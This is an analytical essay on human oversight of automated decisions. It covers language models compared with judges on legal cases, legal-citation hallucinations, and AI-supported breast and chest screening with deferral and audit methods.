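A stronger reply is that people protect against gross faults. Green mentions the Allegheny study only briefly, as an exception to the general pattern, but a fully automated hotline would have acted on every wrong score until somebody noticed the fault. An agency might accept slightly worse decisions in ordinary cases to avoid that. The value of this protection depends on the alternatives. A routine program that compared the live data with the stored records might have found the missing facts sooner and for less money.

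Angelova and colleagues instead conclude from their results that the right policy depends on who overrides the score. A court that let only its best judges depart from the score would make fewer errors, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify those judges reliably. Courts could more easily teach all judges which facts are worth considering, or add those facts to the score.

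Green would keep people involved in these decisions, but would require an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that the system suits the task and that staff can oversee it effectively, and then to win public approval. The Colorado trial is the kind of evidence this would require. It counts against Green's pessimism about oversight but supports the demand for proof. A court could not easily copy that trial, because no hospital record shows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But where cases reach judges more or less at random, a court could repeat the calculation from the mid-Atlantic city to find out whether its judges' overrides are helping.

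## Language models as judges when a rule gives an unjust result

A bail decision is a prediction that later events can prove wrong, but most legal decisions apply a rule to facts. In those decisions, the difficult exception is a case where the rule applies exactly as written and gives a bad result. Lawmakers write rules for the usual case, much as developers fit a system to common examples, so the law has a much older counterpart to the right to be an exception that Cen and Raghavan proposed for data-driven rules.

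Aristotle argued that because laws have to be general, a judge facing a case the lawmaker did not foresee should decide it as the lawmaker would have done. He called this equity, and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the shape of a stone. The twentieth-century legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described another source of freedom for judges, the open texture of rules. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but its words do not settle whether it covers roller skates, so somebody has to choose. An ambulance collecting an injured child raises both problems, because a judge could decide either that it is not a "vehicle" in the rule's sense or that it is one but should be allowed in anyway.

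Judges have begun asking language models questions of this kind. In an April 2026 lecture, the law professor Eric Posner described a federal appeals judge who had asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* More than 60% of the federal judges who responded to a survey used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that asking a model what a word means assumes there is one correct answer, which is doubtful in the cases that reach a court.

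### A war-crimes appeal

Posner and a co-author have run two experiments comparing models with real judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports the earlier one and first appeared in January 2025. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that 31 US federal judges had already decided in a study, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016).

The case was adapted from a real appeal at the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military commander had supplied an army that murdered civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that his help was "specifically directed" at the crimes. The experiment varied the earlier ruling that judges received and the portrayal of the defendant, which gave four versions of the case. Some judges received a ruling that such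 proof was unnecessary, so the conviction should stand, and others received a ruling that it was necessary. The defendant either regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. His later attitude has little or no bearing on whether he aided the crimes.

Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version. They also had results from 91 law students, whom Spamann and Klöhn had tested on the same case in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024). The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report between groups.

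| Earlier ruling | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Supports conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Supports reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Supports reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o and the students responded to the earlier ruling and hardly at all to the defendant's character, while the judges did the opposite. Overall, the judges upheld the conviction of the sympathetic defendant 56% of the time and that of the unsympathetic one 93% of the time. Spamann and Klöhn's own summary gives a larger gap, 45%. None of the judges mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons.

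A formalist judge applies the rules whatever the result. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to fairness, policy and their own preferences, and many of them think judges should. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a formalist, but it was not a strict one, since it upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time even when the earlier ruling supported overturning it. That ruling was persuasive rather than binding, so no vote was strictly wrong.

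The evidence that sympathy swayed the judges is weak. Judging from the percentages, only eight of the 31 voted to reverse, six of them in the version where the ruling supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. Three judges who voted to reverse gave reasons suggesting they meant to uphold, so at least one of those six votes was probably a mistake. The finding that judges paid little attention to precedent is better supported. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) tested 299 judges from seven countries on a similar appeal and again found no effect of precedent.

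Posner and Saran tried several ways of making GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, it mentioned the defendant's remorse but dismissed it. When they asked for a realist approach in the version where it had always upheld the conviction, it upheld the conviction again and explained why the law was good policy. The defendant's character affected its decisions only when they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. They report that it was then more willing to convict the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of how sympathy affected the judges. They also repeated the original experiment 14 times with other models or settings, and 12 of the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

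### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Few judges see a war-crimes appeal, so the later experiment used a routine problem. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given to 61 federal judges in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. A woman is badly hurt in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judge has to decide only which state's law applies.

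Three features varied, giving eight versions:

1. The court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule, which is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which the judge decides which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and uses that state's law.
2. The accident happened in Kansas and both friends lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
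3. Either the injured woman or the driver was the more sympathetic person. One version of a character might be a paramedic and another a drug dealer.

The researchers defined the correct answer in advance. In Wyoming it was the law of the state where the accident happened. In South Dakota it was the law of the state where both friends lived at the time, because the state's supreme court had decided two earlier cases that way. Sympathy was supposed to make no difference, and the researchers detected no effect from it on the judges or GPT-5.

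GPT-5 gave the correct answer in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. The judges gave it in 32 of 61 cases, or 52%.

| Court | Accident | Correct law | Judges correct | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

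The 52% mostly reflects South Dakota's standard, which 48 of the 61 judges had to apply. Of those judges, 46% were right. Under Wyoming's rule, ten of 13 judges were right (77%), although with so few judges the true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 95%.

Posner and Saran also doubt that the standard has only one right answer. Judges applying it must consider where the injury and the careless driving happened, as well as where the people lived. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas. If both answers are acceptable in South Dakota, only Wyoming allows a fair comparison. GPT-5 still did better there, but against only 13 people.

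The 200 runs are GPT-5's repeated answers to eight versions of the same dispute, so the rule of three's upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate doesn't apply to other disputes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 was as consistent as GPT-5 but no more accurate than the judges. It always chose the state where the friends lived, which was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run.

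### Correcting the law or misreading it

The judges' choices had surprisingly little to do with the law. They chose Kansas in nine of the 28 cases where it was correct (32%) and in ten of the 33 where it was not (30%). They favored Nebraska, which 42 of the 61 judges chose. If they had all tossed coins, a split this uneven would happen only about once in 200 times.

Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought the cap unjust. Many American judges dislike such caps, and 14 state supreme courts have struck them down. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023), a law-blog summary of the experiment, also reports some bias in favour of the injured party. The two Wyoming judges who wrongly avoided the cap did so openly, both relying on a public policy exception. On this reading, many of the errors the experiment counts are decisions judges made to avoid an unjust result.

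Many of the mistakes were more ordinary. In South Dakota, 26 judges gave the wrong answer, and 14 of them wrote that the friends lived in different states. The driver had moved away, but only after the accident, and the law depends on where people lived when it happened. Some judges could still have made this mistake because it let them avoid the cap. An innocent misreading should lead judges to avoid the cap about as often as to impose it. Nine of the 14 avoided it and five imposed it, which is too close to an even split to show whether the mistake was innocent.

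None of the 17 South Dakota judges who wrongly avoided the cap mentioned it in their reasons. GPT-4o, which Posner and Saran also tested, made 21 errors in 200 runs, each time by avoiding the cap. It mentioned the cap in seven of its explanations.

Even if the judges did act on a dislike of the cap, that is not quite what Aristotle meant by equity, which concerns cases the lawmakers overlooked. A cap on damages has no effect on minor injuries, so a legislature that passes one intends it for people as badly hurt as this woman. The war-crimes appeal has the same limitation, because lawmakers could hardly have failed to foresee that someone who aided a crime might later feel remorse. Neither experiment includes a case like the ambulance in the park, where applying the rule would plainly serve no purpose.

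In the lecture, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The argument, which *Judge AI* makes at more length, is that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than professionals because it decided the appeal as students did, and students are worse judges. This assumes that the difference between judges and students is skill. But students practise exactly this sort of exercise, while a judge may not have studied the subject for decades, so professionals could be better judges in general but worse at this task. Bail judges had plenty of freedom to make exceptions and mostly chose the wrong ones, so experience alone is weak evidence that a departure from the rule is wise.

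Posner sees three obstacles to replacing judges with language models. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Judges also belong to a system of courts that respond to one another and to political pressure, which would be hard to reproduce. Models also learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which may leave out what influenced the judge.

The first objection also applies to people, since the judges in the war-crimes appeal never mentioned the defendant's character. The last objection is more serious for a data-trained system. If judges make exceptions for reasons they keep out of their opinions, the decisive fact is missing from the record, and adding more opinions will not supply it. Posner and Saran raise the related doubt that a future model that reproduced all of the judges' past decisions might still decide differently from them in an edge case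 unlike any of those decisions.

### Law or justice, but not both

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied the conflict between rules and fairness more directly. They used six short scenarios to collect about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

The people balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents had little effect. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less rigid. Their decisions also varied much less than people's did.

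Whoever writes the instruction to such a model therefore decides in advance how it will treat exceptions. A model told to follow the law might fine the ambulance driver, while one told to be just might let in any driver who gives a persuasive excuse.

The models seem to understand the purpose of a rule. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments in which a rule's wording and its purpose can conflict. If a rule bans shoes to keep a floor clean, for example, someone in brand-new shoes breaks the wording but does no harm. In earlier experiments of this kind, models and people agreed very closely on whether someone had broken the rule. A model can evidently recognise such a conflict and still not weigh one side against the other when it decides a case. Katz and Zamir tested three models, all from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

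Averages can also make people seem to weigh competing considerations when they don't. Suppose 60% of judges would excuse a claimant who filed a day late because the court's clerk had given the wrong date. Each judge may have weighed the deadline against the unfairness, or 60% may always favour fairness while 40% always enforce deadlines. To tell which, researchers would have to give the same judges several versions of the case, in which the claimant stands to lose 100 dollars, a year's wages or a home, and see whether their decisions change.

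### How to tell correction from error

A similar design could distinguish judges who correct harsh rules from judges who merely make mistakes. Researchers would write pairs of cases under the same rule. A panel of lawyers and laypeople would agree beforehand that applying the rule in one case would defeat its purpose. In the other, the rule would work as intended. Researchers would independently vary how likeable the parties are, and each judge would decide many cases, some of them twice a few weeks apart.

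A judge who corrects harsh rules would depart from them often when they give an unjust result and rarely in ordinary cases, and would do the same if given the same case again. A careless judge would depart from the rules about equally often in both kinds of case. A judge swayed by sympathy would depart from them whenever the more likeable party would otherwise lose.

The results would also show the drawbacks of equity. Suppose a rule gives an unjust result in 20 of 1,000 cases (both figures are invented).

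| | Unjust results corrected | Wrong departures in ordinary cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who departs in 80% of unjust cases and 2% of ordinary ones | 16 | about 20 | about 24 |
| Judge who departs in 20% of both | 4 | 196 | 212 |
| Model that never departs | 0 | 0 | 20 |

As in the bail example, the excellent judge makes slightly more errors than the rigid model. It is still the better choice if an unjust result does at least about 1.2 times as much harm as a wrong departure, which seems likely if the rule was worth departing from. For the careless judge to be the better choice, an unjust result would have to do 49 times as much harm. An experiment like Posner and Saran's, which scores every departure as an error, could not show that the excellent judge is better than the rigid model.

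The test would leave out cases on which the panel disagreed, which include most of what Hart meant by open texture. Accuracy can't be scored in those cases, so the argument for a human judge rests on who ought to make the choice. Posner wanted a human to make it, even if it amounts to a coin flip, so that people could argue about it.

### Law that few people cite

Posner and Saran gave the models the legal sources they needed, in full or in summary. In practice, someone has to find those sources, and the exception to a rule may be in a ruling that hardly anyone cites.

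In 2024, Matthew Dahl and colleagues published tests of several language models on questions about US federal court cases. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), the share of answers with false statements ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Meta's Llama 2. The models invented less about well-known Supreme Court decisions than about lower courts and little-cited cases, as one would expect, since less of their training text covers them.

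Those models are now obsolete, but the problem remains. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reviews the later evidence. Commercial research tools that search a legal database before answering gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, although some had been advertised by their makers as free of hallucinations. Across eight generations of ChatGPT models, the rate of invented citations did not fall steadily, and GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Yet in the car-accident case, where the models were given the legal sources, accuracy rose from 90% for GPT-4o to 100% for GPT-5. Models have become better at applying law they are given, but not reliably better at recalling it. These overall rates do not show how many of the remaining errors come from obscure cases.

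*Commit or Abstain?* also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Some concern judges' own orders. The count grows as more people use the tools and includes only the hallucinations that somebody caught, so it does not measure how often the tools make errors.

A citation can also be real but not support the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that a dissenting opinion or an agency's FAQ does not carry the authority of a controlling statute. Software can check whether a case exists far more easily than it can check whether the case settles the point.

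Suppose a state gives injured people two years to sue, and one little-known appeal ruling stops the clock for anyone in a coma. A model that was not trained on or given the ruling would reject a coma patient's claim. That result would be unjust, and even the strictest formalist would call it wrong, because the exception is part of the law. A model like GPT-5 would probably apply the ruling correctly if given it, but someone has to suspect that it exists. A lawyer might, but a claimant without one may start from a mistaken idea of the law, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* warns that the model is then likely to accept the mistake and build on it.

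## Breast screening: using an AI score to decide how many people read each scan

A person can correct a system's mistake on an unusual case only by looking at that case, but no hospital has enough experts to look closely at every case. The usual compromise is deferral, in which software scores every case and people spend most of their time on those that seem difficult. The largest trial of deferral is in breast screening. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), although more than 99% of the women screened have no cancer and breast radiologists are scarce.

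### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden either to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by a program called Transpara. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure:

1. Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
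2. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9. Two read each scan that scored 10, which 7.2% of scans did.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas, but only after reading the scan themselves.
4. They had instructions to call back women with scores in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

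A radiologist therefore still looked at every scan, and the score only decided whether a second radiologist did too. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, including interval cancers, which are those found between screenings or within two years. The counts of interval cancers come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

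| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI support was at most 20% worse on this measure, and the result was narrowly within that limit.

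The gain in sensitivity comes partly from how cancers are counted. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 420 recorded cancers and the other group had 355. Chance may explain some of the difference. The other extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years, and finding such cancers raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the ordinary readers had found 65 more of them and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, their sensitivity would have been 327 out of 420, or 78%.

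Finding such cancers early may save lives, or it may mean treating women for tumours that would never have harmed them. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, but the largest increase by grade was in the least aggressive cancers, from 67 to 100. If AI support is finding dangerous cancers earlier, fewer advanced ones should turn up in later screening rounds. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers plan to check the next round.

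### Which cancers were missed more often

Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, with AI support and 40 without it. If AI support made no difference to finding them, a split at least this uneven would still happen about one time in three. But AI support raised the detection of all other invasive cancers by 35%, and a difference that large between lobular and other cancers would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. This is suggestive, but the lobular result drew attention because it stood out in a long table of types, grades and stages, so chance is a more likely explanation than the 3% figure implies.

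It is also unclear whether the software or the missing second reader would be responsible. Hernström and colleagues mention an earlier study that did not find lower AI scores for lobular cancers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, software missed two of 15 lobular cancers, and at least one human first reader missed six. (Several people read each scan, so the humans had more chances to miss something.)

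The other exception was in-situ cancers, which are still confined to the milk ducts or lobules. Screening found 90.7% of them with AI support and 91.8% without it, but there were only seven interval cancers of this kind in one group and four in the other. The trial had too few cases of truly rare types to compare. It found one angiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, among 106,000 women.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports the AI scores of 1,254 cancers, of which radiologists found 949 at screening and 305 were interval cancers, diagnosed between screenings. Sixty-nine of the 949 scored below 10, and for 21 of those 69, only one of the two radiologists had flagged the scan. Under the Swedish rule, a single reader would see these scans and might miss about half of the 21, or roughly 1% of the cancers that double reading finds. But 122 of the interval cancers scored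 10, and two radiologists had passed all of them. Even if the score helped find only a fraction of those 122, the gain would be worth the missed cancers.

Newer software may not help much with the remaining interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a later one. The share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share of interval cancers with that score hardly changed (45.0% and 44.5%). Some interval cancers may have been invisible at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier scans for 46 interval cancers and saw no sign of cancer in 19, even when they knew it was there.

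### Choosing a threshold

The simplest form of deferral is a threshold on the score. The Norwegian data show the trade-off that would come from letting software clear low-scoring scans without a radiologist reading them, a step the Swedish trial did not take.

| Scores cleared by software | Women without cancer cleared | Screen-detected cancers lost (of 949) | Interval cancers also cleared (of 305) |
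|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 3 | 23 |
| 1 to 3 | 41% | 6 | 47 |
| 1 to 5 | 58% | 15 | 74 |
| 1 to 7 | 73% | 26 | 109 |

A threshold is guaranteed only for the cases used to choose it. Relying on it for other cases means assuming that a score of 3 will mean the same thing next year and at another hospital. The hip-fracture detector's scores did not keep their meaning when it moved from Adelaide to Stanford. The losses in the table are also averages over all cancers, so they could hide the loss of every case of one rare type.

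### Learning when to defer

A threshold takes no account of how good the doctors are. If they do no better than the software on its least certain cases, passing those cases on wastes their time. Learned deferral estimates from past cases where a person would improve the result. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe a system called CoDoC, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. CoDoC needs three facts about each past case: the diagnostic software's score, the doctor's opinion and the true answer. For a score *z* low enough that the software would clear the patient, the benefit of asking a doctor is, in simplified notation,

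$$A(z)=\lambda\,f_1(z)\,c(z)-(1-\lambda)\,f_0(z)\,a(z)$$

Here *f*₁ and *f*₀ measure how common the score is among people with and without the disease, *c* is the chance that a doctor catches the disease at that score, and *a* is the chance that a doctor raises a false alarm. The hospital chooses λ, the weight it gives to sensitivity over specificity. CoDoC defers whenever *A*(*z*) is positive. A similar formula covers high scores.

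Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC in a simulation using past British mammograms. Double reading had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. When CoDoC decided which scans went to double reading, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%, and the average number of readings per scan fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

The rule is mathematically the best possible one that uses only the score, provided that past cases resemble new ones. But every quantity in the formula is an average over all patients with the same score. Suppose 10,000 scans share a low score, and ten of them show a rare cancer. A radiologist who read them all would find eight of the cancers but also call back 200 healthy women, which is 25 false alarms for each cancer found. If the hospital accepts at most 20, CoDoC won't send any of the scans to a radiologist, and those eight cancers will go undetected.

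The researchers measured this limit on five commercial programs that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. CoDoC improved three of them. For the other two, the researchers gave the deferral rule an unfair advantage by training it on the test answers, and it still gained almost nothing. The doctors may well have been right about some patients whom those programs got wrong, but the scores did not show which patients those were.

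Adding an estimate of the system's uncertainty can reduce the number of cases it passes on. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) describes a method that matched an earlier one's accuracy in detecting fluid around the lungs while passing on 36% of patients instead of 69%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, does come with a guarantee. Instead of one answer, the software gives a list that includes the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. One version works like this:

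1. Take 999 past cases that played no part in training the system.
2. For each case, calculate a misfit, which is 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the true answer.
3. Sort the misfits from smallest to largest and use the 950th as the limit.
4. For a new case, list every possible answer whose misfit is within the limit. If the list has exactly one answer, the software decides. Otherwise, a person does.

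If the new case comes from the same source as the 999, its misfit is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it has at least a 95% chance of being within the limit, however bad the system is. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any of the old ones wouldn't change the probabilities. This assumption fails if the new case comes from a new scanner or a different population.

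The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In breast screening, software could comfortably meet a 95% guarantee by listing only "no cancer" for every woman. In general, if a subgroup makes up a share *w* of all cases,

$$\text{overall coverage}=(1-w)\times\text{coverage of the rest}+w\times\text{coverage of the subgroup}$$

where coverage is how often the list includes the true answer. If *w* is 1%, coverage of 96% for everyone else gives 95% overall even if the subgroup's coverage is zero. The guarantee also applies to all cases together, not to those the software decides. If it decides 500 of 1,000 cases and all 50 failures fall among them, it is wrong in 10% of its decisions.

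Developers can fix this by setting a separate limit for each subgroup, such as women with lobular cancer. Each limit needs at least 19 past cases from its subgroup for a 95% guarantee, and 99 for a 99% guarantee. With fewer, the list has to include every answer, so all such cases go to a person, which is sensible. But someone must have named the subgroup beforehand. If the subgroup is defined by diagnosis, the software must also test each possible diagnosis against its own limit, because the diagnosis isn't yet known. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind for every individual without further assumptions about the data.

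### Detecting unfamiliar scans

Another approach is to use software to check whether a scan resembles the training data, regardless of the diagnosis. The software might reduce each image to a list of numbers, measure how far a new image lies from the training images, and pass it to a person if the distance is greater than for 95% of ordinary scans. A person then has to check about 5% of ordinary scans, but the software is not guaranteed to catch any particular share of the unusual ones, because nobody can specify in advance all the ways a scan can be unusual.

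The method assumes that the software will rate medically unusual cases as unusual. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) found that this assumption can fail. They trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable a picture was. The models then rated photographs of house numbers, a kind of picture absent from their training data, as more probable than new photographs of animals and vehicles.

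Distance works well for detecting obvious differences, such as a metal hip or an X-ray of the wrong body part. It would probably not have caught the displaced hip fracture that the Adelaide network seems to have treated as healthy bone, and a broken-leg case looks completely ordinary.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

The central weakness of all these methods is that the system does not pass on a case for further human review when it is confidently wrong. In the Norwegian data, 26 cancers had the lowest possible score, and a rule that cleared scans with that score would have put those women in the lowest-risk group.

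The problem is most serious when software clears a scan and no person looks at it. Several companies and hospitals have tested this on chest X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 such studies, four of which are shown in the table. The counts in the last two rows are approximate because the reviewers reconstructed them from published accuracy figures.

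| Patients | X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays among those cleared | Share of all abnormal X-rays that were cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 130 | 10 (7.7%) | 0.9% |
| British hospitals | 545 | 147 (27%) | 5.5% |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 936,252 | 749 (0.08%) | 3.8% |
| General population, India | 1,010,825 | 1,011 (0.1%) | 33% |

In the Indian study, the software cleared a third of the abnormal X-rays. Even so, 99.9% of the X-rays it cleared were normal, because only about 3 in 1,000 of all the X-rays were abnormal. The Danish software missed fewer than 1% of abnormal X-rays, but missing so few meant that it cleared only 28% of the normal ones.

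Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for use. Their own study has by far the best results in the review, with 290 misses among 260,348 abnormal X-rays and no false alarms. But by those numbers, 45% of people in a general screening programme had abnormal X-rays, while the usual figure, according to the review, is between 1% and 20%. The researchers seem to have counted as abnormal every X-ray that the software did not clear, which would make false alarms impossible.

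There is a better case for clearing X-rays automatically. Many abnormalities are minor, and *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* reports that software could clear half of the normal X-rays while remaining very sensitive to urgent findings. Radiologists miss abnormalities too. In the Danish study, their original reports had missed about 28% of the abnormal X-rays.

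But a radiologist's mistakes are easier to discover. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that hospitals normally find errors by comparing one reading with another, which is impossible if nobody reads the X-ray. They suggest that radiologists check a random sample of the X-rays that the software clears. By the rule of three, 3,000 checks without a miss would show that at most about 0.1% of cleared X-rays were abnormal. The Indian software would come close to that rate despite clearing a third of the abnormal X-rays, so an audit must also include known abnormal cases.

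Nash and colleagues also give an example in which the software could be right about the image and still mislead. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. The reasons for the CT scan are in the doctor's request, which the software may not take into account. British rules currently require a human to sign each report, so hospitals there cannot let software clear X-rays on its own.

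### Readers who expect to find nothing

Keeping a person involved does not fully solve the problem, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%.

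The MASAI researchers used this effect deliberately, showing radiologists the score so that they would be more alert to cancer in high-scoring scans and raise fewer false alarms in the rest. If 87% of the cancers found in the trial scored 10, as with the same version of Transpara in the later comparison, radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 13 of the scans that scored 10 and about 1 in 1,100 of the others. Being more alert when a scan scored 10 probably helped them find more cancers. But when a scan with cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads it instead of two, and the score gives that radiologist a reason not to expect cancer.

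Readers are also prone to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The ratings used a scale with several categories, so a wrong rating did not always mean a missed cancer.

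The Swedish radiologists were less compliant. They were told to call back all the women whose scans had the very highest scores, except for obvious false alarms, but they called back only 39% of them. However, a false alarm is easier to reject than false reassurance, because the software marks a suspicious area that the radiologist can examine, while a low score comes with no particular area to check.

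A screening programme could send a random 5% of the scans that scored below 10 to a second radiologist who does not see the score. In a trial the size of MASAI, this would add about 2,500 readings and reduce the saving in readings from 44% to about 42%. At a rate of 1 in 1,100, the sample would include only about two detectable cancers. The check might reveal a major fault in the software, but showing that the software was missing one rare type of cancer would take many years or pooled results from many countries.
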